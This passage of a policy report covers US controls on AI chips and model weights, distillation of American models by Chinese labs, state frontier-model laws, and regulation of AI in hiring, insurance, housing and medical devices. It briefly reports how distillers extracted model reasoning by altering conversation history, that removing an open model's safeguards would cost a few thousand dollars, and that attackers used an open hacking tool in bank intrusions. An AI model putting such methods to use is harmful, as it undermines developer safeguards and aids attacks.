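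These forecasts were made when the rule was a week old, and people close to the companies may have reasons to stress its burden. Z.AI has also found ways to economise. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. If the forecasts are right, however, the rule could slow the spread substantially. Longer intervals between releases at the leading Chinese companies would leave open-weight models further behind hosted ones, unless another developer released comparable open-weight models in their place.

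### Weights

Restrictions on chips cannot contain a model that already exists, so the bureau's January 2025 framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, also covered finished models. It required a licence to export the weights of any *closed-weight model* (one whose developer had not published the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The requirement also applied to closed-weight models trained abroad on chips made with US technology.

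Companies based in the United States or 18 allied places, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for anyone else. Customers anywhere could still use the same models over the internet, since the rule put no new limits on hosted access.

The bureau's argument for strictness was that a single leak, to a terrorist organisation for instance, could be permanent. The same argument applies with at least equal force to weights that a developer publishes, yet the rule left those out. The bureau gave several reasons:

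- It did not generally require licences for published weights.
- No open-weight model was then known to have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the best ones were weaker than the best closed models.
- Small research groups used open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies used them for products such as translation tools.
- For the time being, these benefits outweighed the risks.

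Under this exemption, a developer needed permission to send its weights to one company in Brazil, and would probably be refused, but could publish them to the whole world without asking. The bureau gave up little control by allowing this in January 2025, since it knew of no published model above the threshold. The exemption would have mattered much more once such models appeared.

Under the rule, someone who fine-tuned a published model and kept the result private did not need a licence to export it unless the extra training used more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the operations used in the original training, whichever was higher. The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, because nobody would have a reason to steal a model when a better one was free to download.

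That second exemption is sensible, but it let foreign developers shrink the rule's coverage. Whenever one of them published a better model, the closed models it overtook would no longer need a licence. By Raschka's measure, open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones in December 2026, so export control would have protected a new closed model for only a few months.

Nobody can say how well the diffusion rule would have worked. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the bureau told its officials not to enforce it, according to a later update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The November 2026 rule on remote access formally withdrew the diffusion rule and deleted the export category for model weights. Developers still have a commercial reason to guard unpublished weights,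 but not the legal reason that the licence requirement would have added.

### Copying

Through *distillation*, a company can give its own model some of a stronger model's abilities without stealing the stronger model's weights. It sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The result is not an exact copy, but it costs much less to develop. Stanford researchers used this method to imitate ChatGPT in 2023, and developers also use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

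American companies say that Chinese competitors now use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, on an industrial scale. According to Defense One (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February 2026 of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. In the same month, OpenAI told members of the House China committee that it had seen signs of continuing distillation attempts by DeepSeek.

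The US government's response began on 22 April, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require assessments of such copying, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The next day the White House science office issued a memorandum on the subject, which named no companies. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the office promised more information sharing among developers, help with detection, and work with industry on holding offenders responsible.

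In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In October, members of both parties proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

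Nearly all of this consists of accusations, proposals and offers of help. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. The *Entity List* names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. Zhipu was already on it and has kept publishing weights. A listing restricts a company's purchases from American suppliers, but it does not prevent anyone from downloading the weights it publishes.

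Only the companies' own measures seem to have had an effect. Zhou describes how Anthropic stopped users from altering the record of earlier conversation, a technique for extracting the model's reasoning, and separated its older models from its newer ones. An anonymous source told The Business Times that improved safeguards of this kind were partly why GLM-5.5 was delayed. This is one person's account, but the delay had already happened, whereas the article's claims about the chip rule are mostly predictions.

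It is difficult to tell how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. A count of exchanges measures how much material a company took, not how much its model improved. The accusers also compete with the accused, and a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees the American measures as a sign of unease about China's advances, especially its open models. The practice itself is well documented. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, that found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Reuters links this partly to the chip controls, since a company short of chips has more to gain from someone else's training.

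Measures against distillation protect only models that people access through an account, because anyone can distill an open-weight model on private computers. The measures also cannot undo a successful copy or stop the copier from publishing the copy's weights.

### Release

The US government has studied whether to restrict the publication of model weights. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some weights.

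This was reasonable given the evidence in 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had not shown any added risk from open models. But monitoring usually detects a dangerous ability after someone has published the model, so the government can restrict the next model but not the one already released. Monitoring therefore works best if officials can test models before release, or can infer from hosted models what open ones will be able to do a few months later.

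The monitoring has since produced some findings. CAISI, which is part of NIST, helped to assess Kimi K3. NIST also identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber operations, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. An American developer reported that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report estimates that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

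In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to major new models for testing before and after release. A House bill of July 2026 would instead authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Such an order could close a hosted service, but once a model's weights are published, it could at most stop American companies from hosting or distributing them.

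The two committees published their joint report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, both Republicans, announced the report in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, and one of its assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, and Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

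The chairs compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They think a model would be harder to trace, because a company can download, adapt and rename it, then build it into other products. Most of their argument concerns dependence on a foreign supplier and hidden faults in ordinary products, not misuse by unsupervised people.

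One of the chairs' examples does concern misuse. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The chairs cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was running downloaded weights, this would be a serious proliferation harm. But DeepSeek also hosts its models, and if the attacker was using a hosted model, a provider could have intervened.

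*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report that makes 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, testing Chinese models systematically, and building an American open-weight alternative. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026).

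These proposals would affect federal contractors and infrastructure operators, who are easy to find, but not criminals, who don't hold federal contracts. A successful American programme would also increase the spread by putting more capable weights into circulation, though that may be worthwhile for a government that worries mainly about Chinese influence.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, came closer to regulating release directly than any of these federal measures. Its final version would have required the developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol before training began, protect the weights against theft, and keep the ability to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable *critical harm*, such as mass casualties from a biological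 weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

The bill did not ban open models, and amendments had softened its effect on them. The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer still controlled. If someone else spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model, that person became responsible for the result. The bill also excluded harm from information that people could reasonably find elsewhere, which was a form of marginal risk test.

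Apart from such expensive changes, the original developer had to consider before release what other people might do by modifying the model. Howard's objection that nobody can show beforehand that a modifiable model is safe still partly applied to this requirement. The bill required reasonable care rather than proof, but a developer can show reasonable care more easily if it can watch how people use the model and correct mistakes. The bill would probably have discouraged developers from openly releasing the largest models, but would not have affected the many models below its thresholds.

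Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. These would be good reasons to prefer rules on use if someone always controlled the use, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose where people run them.

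A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act originally included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
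| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Test for critical harm and withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
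| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53's threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for additional duties on general-purpose models. SB 53 covers *catastrophic risk*, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish frameworks explaining how they assess such risks, when they would decide not to deploy a model, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must follow these frameworks. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

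Publishing weights counts as deployment under SB 53, so a developer that releases weights has to produce the same report as one that hosts its model. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires a state official to approve a model, so a developer could disclose a serious risk and still release the weights if its own framework allowed it.

The laws mainly target a few American companies, most of which had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The laws make it harder for these companies to stop publishing them when competition increases, and they give the states reports of incidents that might otherwise stay private. It is too early to say whether the laws have prevented any harm. New York's has not yet taken effect, and there is no simple way to tell what the companies would have done without California's.

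Some of the developers that matter most for spread may fall outside these laws. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by a standard estimate based on its size and the amount of training text. This is roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold. Later Chinese models are larger, and some may exceed the threshold, but a developer with less than $500 million in revenue still would not be subject to the most extensive duties. California would also have trouble collecting a penalty from a company in Beijing with no assets in the state.

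### China's support for open release

China's government promotes open release. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on its "AI Plus" programme for spreading AI through the economy. The opinions call for supporting open-source communities and open-source projects with international influence, and encourage universities to count contributions to such projects towards students' credits and in staff evaluations.

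Chinese law restricts AI services offered to the Chinese public. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. On their face, they therefore do not stop a foreigner from downloading the model behind a Chinese chatbot.

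The House Homeland Security Committee regards open release as a deliberate strategy for making other countries dependent on Chinese technology. It points to state investment funds and subsidised computing, and it quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The subsidies are better evidence of state strategy than the quotation, since the researchers do not necessarily speak for the government.

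Companies also have their own reasons to release models openly. A developer with too few chips to serve the whole world can still win users by letting them run the model themselves, and foreign customers who would not send data to a Chinese server may accept a model that runs on their own computers. DeepSeek was publishing its weights well before the State Council's opinions of 2025, although China's five-year plan had endorsed open-source communities in 2021. Government support probably makes open release easier to sustain, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

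That support may not last. The House chairs report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could slow the spread of new open-weight models more than any American measure so far, because it would apply to the companies that publish the best of them.

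## How governments have regulated AI products in high-impact settings

Governments have mostly dealt with commercial harms through laws that apply to the organisation that sells or uses an AI product. These laws concentrate on *high-impact settings*, where an error or bias can seriously affect someone's job, credit, health, housing, schooling, liberty or safety. They are separate from export controls and frontier-model laws, which do little for a person who loses a job or medical care because of a product that a company uses lawfully.

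### Harms in hiring, health insurance and chatbots

In 2020 iTutorGroup, which taught English online to students in China, rejected a woman who had applied for a tutoring job. She applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 qualified applicants. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

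That software applied a simple age rule, but bias is harder to notice when a model has learned it from data. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had three open-weight models match more than 500 CVs to more than 500 job descriptions, varying the names on the CVs. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85 per cent of tests and women's names in only 11 per cent. The experiment involved no real hiring decisions, but an employer that ranked candidates this way would see only an ordered list, with no sign of what had produced the order.

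In the US programme Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health cover, mainly to older people. *Refusal of Recovery* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) examined these insurers' refusals to pay for care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022, while it was automating parts of its review process. The timing does not prove that automation caused the increase, and the company says its prediction tool does not make coverage decisions.

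Chatbots can harm people even when they aren't used to make decisions about them. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, found in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* that 72 per cent of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. In 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product had contributed to his death.

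### Why markets and lawsuits may not be enough

Customers can usually respond to a bad product by buying another one, but job applicants and patients can't, because the employer or insurer chooses the software. That buyer may be satisfied with a tool that saves money by wrongly turning people down. An employer loses something when it rejects a good candidate, but it never finds out how that person would have performed, so it has little chance to notice the mistake.

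Chatbots are different because the user chooses the product. The concern is that children judge the risk poorly, and that a company may earn more the longer children talk to its chatbot.

A lawsuit requires someone to suspect that something went wrong. The iTutorGroup applicant could test the software by changing one fact about herself, but most people cannot do this. One rejection is also weak evidence of discrimination. Discrimination usually becomes visible only across many applicants, and the employer or vendor holds their records.

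Even people who know about a decision and can challenge it cheaply often don't. KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appealed against less than 12 per cent of refusals in 2023, although insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82 per cent of those appealed. These figures cover all refusals, with or without AI, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Still, many wrong refusals probably go unchallenged.

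### Audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, tries to produce the missing evidence. It applies to automated tools that score, classify or recommend job candidates, or employees seeking promotion. An employer has to follow these steps:

1. Decide whether the law covers the tool. Under the city's rules, it does if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.
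2. Have an independent auditor check the tool for bias no more than a year before using it. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each race or ethnicity, and of the combinations of these, then divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.75.
3. Publish a summary of the results.
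4. Tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although the result might help someone sue for discrimination. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

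Few employers have published anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer does not have to publish anything if it uses no such tool or gives the tool's output less weight than another factor. Each employer makes that judgement itself, and outsiders cannot check it from a website.

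*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) then examined how the city enforced the law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. Complaints were unlikely to reveal much, because candidates often cannot tell that a tool has treated them unfairly, which is why the law exists.

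These findings point to problems with the law's narrow scope and weak enforcement more than with audits. An auditor can easily calculate an impact ratio without understanding how the model works.

For the same reason, an employer can audit a tool built on a downloaded model. The auditor needs the tool's results and the candidates' sex and race, but doesn't need help from whoever trained the model. A vendor can often arrange one audit using data from many customers, but an employer that has built its own tool must arrange its own audit. If it has too little hiring data, the auditor has to use test data. With no vendor, the city also has no customer list to help it find users.

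### Duties on developers and deployers in Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further than New York City's law by requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination when AI was a substantial factor in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) lists the main burdens on employers as risk management programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures. The EU's AI Act imposes broadly similar duties for high-risk systems.

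The Colorado act was never enforced. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the federal government joined the case. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, but no court decided whether the act was lawful. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the original over the summer.

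The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's new rules on automated decisions, issued under its consumer privacy law, start the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two.

| | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 act | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Those that are a substantial factor in a decision | Those whose output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Those that make a decision without human involvement |
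| Checks before use | Risk management programme and impact assessment | None | Risk assessment |
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough | Yes, including how to opt out |
| After a refusal | Reasons, correction of data, and human review where technically feasible | Explanation of the tool's role, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable | Information about how the tool reached its output; with exceptions, an opt-out or a human appeal |

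Colorado's new act covers more tools than California's rules, and it has no minimum company size. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. They also exclude a tool if a person who understands its output reviews the case and has authority to change the decision.

Suppose a Colorado landlord buys a tool that scores prospective tenants. Under the 2026 act:

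1. The developer gives the landlord documents describing the tool's intended uses, its known harmful uses and limitations, the categories of data used to train it, and how to monitor it.
2. The landlord posts a notice that it uses the tool in these decisions.
3. If the score contributes to a refusal, the landlord has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it. The applicant can also ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used.
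4. The applicant can have factual errors corrected, though not the score itself, and can ask a person to reconsider. The reviewer must have authority to overrule the tool, look at the primary evidence, and not simply default to the tool's output.
5. If the landlord ignores these duties, only the attorney general can enforce them. Until 2030 he must usually allow 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless it was knowing or repeated.

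A rental applicant cannot sue under the new act but can still sue under existing discrimination law. A court would then divide the fault between the landlord and the developer, and neither could use a contract to pass on the cost of its own discrimination.

The new act gives a rejected person much more information than New York City's law does, but it relies more on that person to act. A tenant can learn that the landlord used the wrong income figure and have it corrected, but one explanation won't show whether the tool rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of White ones. The act doesn't require anyone to calculate those rates. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

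The act also largely exempts insurers that follow Colorado's separate insurance rules, health organisations covered by federal privacy law, and medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It would therefore have had little effect on insurance refusals like those the Senate investigated. The act does not cover general chatbots if nobody markets them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid using them for such decisions, but Colorado passed a separate chatbot safety act in 2026.

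Enforcement may be limited at first. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the financial year ending in June 2027, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The department had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

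The landlord could instead build the scoring tool itself from a general-purpose open-weight model. The act does not treat a company that makes a tool only for internal use as a developer. Nor does it treat the model's publisher as one, unless the publisher designed or promoted the model for such decisions. If neither is a developer, nobody has to describe the training data or the model's limitations. The landlord must still give the applicant a notice, an explanation and a human review, and is still liable for discrimination, but it may know very little about why its tool produces a given score.

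Downloading only partly explains this gap. If a landlord built the same tool on a hosted general-purpose model, the provider might also have no duties under the act if its terms prohibited such use. The landlord could at least ask the provider about the model, and the provider could correct it or end the service.

### Approval before sale for medical devices

Software that diagnoses or treats disease is generally a medical device under US law, so the FDA can require evidence before anyone sells it. How closely the FDA reviews a device depends on its risk. The riskiest devices need full approval. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process. Later products can usually get clearance by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, and most AI devices have taken this easier route.

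In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device it allowed to diagnose diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting the image. Its developer had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that it detected 87 per cent of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the others. Abràmoff founded the company, but it had set the required accuracy before the trial, which left little room to choose a target that suited the results. In 2020 the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, as substantially equivalent, after its developer had also run a clinical trial.

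Many devices reach the market with much less evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical testing. These numbers do not measure how many patients the devices injured, because a recall can be a minor software correction and happens only after someone finds a fault.

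Approval before sale is difficult to apply to AI because a developer may want to retrain a model after the FDA has reviewed it. Since December 2022, the law has let the agency approve certain changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. For example, the developer of an eye-screening device might plan to retrain it on pictures from a new camera. The plan would describe the change, the data and tests the developer will use, and the accuracy the new version must reach. It would also assess the benefits and risks. If the new version passes, the developer can release it without another application, though a change outside the plan may require one.

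This is a sensible compromise, since requiring a new application for every improvement would keep older and possibly worse versions in use. But the FDA does not check each result before the new version reaches patients, so the agency relies on the developer to run the tests honestly and keep records that inspectors can examine.

Approval also has no effect on products that never go through it. The faulty sepsis tool on the California committee's list of cases, for example, reached hospitals without FDA authorisation. The agency first authorised an AI tool for predicting sepsis in 2024. A 2016 law excludes some software that advises doctors from FDA device regulation, provided, among other conditions, that the doctor can independently review the reasons for its advice.

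A company that sells a medical device built on a downloaded model has to meet the same standard as any other manufacturer. FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software makes the manufacturer responsible for the device's safety even though it did not write, and cannot control, every component. If nobody can supply details of the model's training, the manufacturer has to make up for the missing information with its own tests. One advantage of downloaded weights over a hosted model is that they stay the same until the manufacturer changes them.

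The rules are less clear when a hospital builds a tool for its own patients. Licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice are exempt from FDA registration, and the agency has traditionally focused on manufacturers that sell to others. A hospital with a downloaded model and a few engineers could therefore start using a diagnostic tool that no regulator had reviewed. Malpractice law would still apply, but only after a patient had been hurt.

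### Discrimination and consumer law

Many cases about AI rely on laws that do not mention it. In discrimination cases, a plaintiff can sometimes win without proving intent, because some laws also prohibit *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a vendor of hiring software, for discrimination, rather than suing an employer. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used the software and had been rejected every time, once within an hour in the middle of the night. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent when its software screened candidates. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers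 using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue. The rulings make it more plausible that a single case could change a product thousands of employers use, though they did not find that Workday had discriminated.

State authorities can investigate before anyone has sued. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's lending model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test for this. An individual borrower would have found it very hard to discover either problem.

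Consumer protection law covers careless use of AI as well as false advertising. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. Rite Aid's system had wrongly matched thousands of customers to people suspected of shoplifting, and the FTC alleged that the company had not properly tested the technology's accuracy or trained its staff. Rite Aid had obtained the technology from vendors, so the case also showed other deployers that buying a system does not relieve them of the duty to check it.

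General law can also apply to events that no legislature planned for. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

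This method is slow and depends on who is willing to sue. Mobley filed his case in February 2023, and more than two years passed before the court let other applicants join. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. States and individuals can still bring them where the law allows, but they lack some of the federal agencies' investigative powers.

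Discrimination law still applies to an employer or lender that builds its system on a downloaded model, but the victim can no longer sue a vendor as well. Mobley's theory depends on a vendor that screens candidates on an employer's behalf, and someone who merely publishes weights does not do that. A case against a vendor can also correct the product for all its customers, while a case against an employer corrects only that employer's system. A company that offers a companion chatbot built on open weights can still be sued, but there may be nobody to hold responsible if a teenager runs the model at home.

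### The federal effort to override state laws

States have written most of the recent American rules on commercial AI, and the Trump administration wants to override, or *preempt*, many of them. A valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, and a federal agency's regulation can do the same if Congress has authorized the agency to issue it. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law.

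The president's order of 11 December 2025, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore worked through other means:

- The attorney general was to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to certain federal broadband funds.
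- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.
- The FTC was to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers were to draft legislation, leaving alone state laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

The child safety exception applies only to the draft legislation, so the order does not stop the task force from challenging a state law on chatbots for minors.

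The order named Colorado's 2024 act as an example of a law that might force models to give false results. The Justice Department (2026) made a different argument when it joined xAI's case against the act in April. It said the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument could affect far more than AI if a court accepted it, since other laws also prohibit disparate impact. Colorado replaced the act before any court had to rule on the argument.

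The federal case probably made the rewrite more urgent, but it was not the only cause. The legislature had postponed the act in August 2025, before the executive order, and National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) describes two years of delays and failed amendments.

On 1 July the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". By then Polis had signed the replacement for Colorado's law, which has no separate duty to prevent discrimination. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the proposal leaves the scope of this implied preemption unresolved. EPIC argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. An agency can use a policy statement to announce how it reads a statute, but courts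 would decide whether that reading displaces a state's law.

Congress has not settled the matter either. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the AI bills that House committees had passed that summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

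The FRONTIER Act would affect different state laws from the ones the administration has attacked. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules for deployers and users, and protections for minors. It therefore threatens laws like California's SB 53 much more than Colorado's rules for landlords and employers. On 19 November Trahan proposed giving states more room by letting any state law stand if it is more protective than the federal one.

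At the end of November 2026, no federal statute or court ruling had overridden a state AI law, and a House with a Democratic majority was due to inherit the question in January. The effect of any federal override may depend heavily on how courts read the word "developer". An employer that fine-tunes a downloaded model to rank job applicants is plainly a deployer, but a court could call it a developer too. If it did, a federal law meant for a few frontier companies might also limit what states can require of the employer, the only organisation they can question about the tool.

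## How rules on commercial use can encourage spread

A rule meant to make chatbots or hiring tools safer can also lead more people to use AI without supervision. It may drive users away from the services it covers and toward models that already exist (*displacement*). It may also offer developers lighter duties if they publish their weights (an *openness exemption*), which can put a new model into circulation permanently.

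### What each mechanism requires

Suppose a legislature requires companion chatbots to check users' ages, limit romantic role-play and respond when someone seems suicidal. Displacement makes total harm rise only if four things are true:

1. The rule makes the regulated service noticeably more expensive, less convenient or less appealing.
2. Users can get a substitute that the rule does not reach, such as a downloaded model or a foreign service.
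3. Enough of them switch, instead of accepting the change or giving up chatbots.
4. The substitute is more harmful than the original service was before the rule.

Proliferation harm is a greater concern when users move to a downloaded model than when they move to one hosted by a foreign company, because the company can still close accounts and correct faults.

An openness exemption works through developers' choices. It increases the spread of dangerous capabilities under these conditions:

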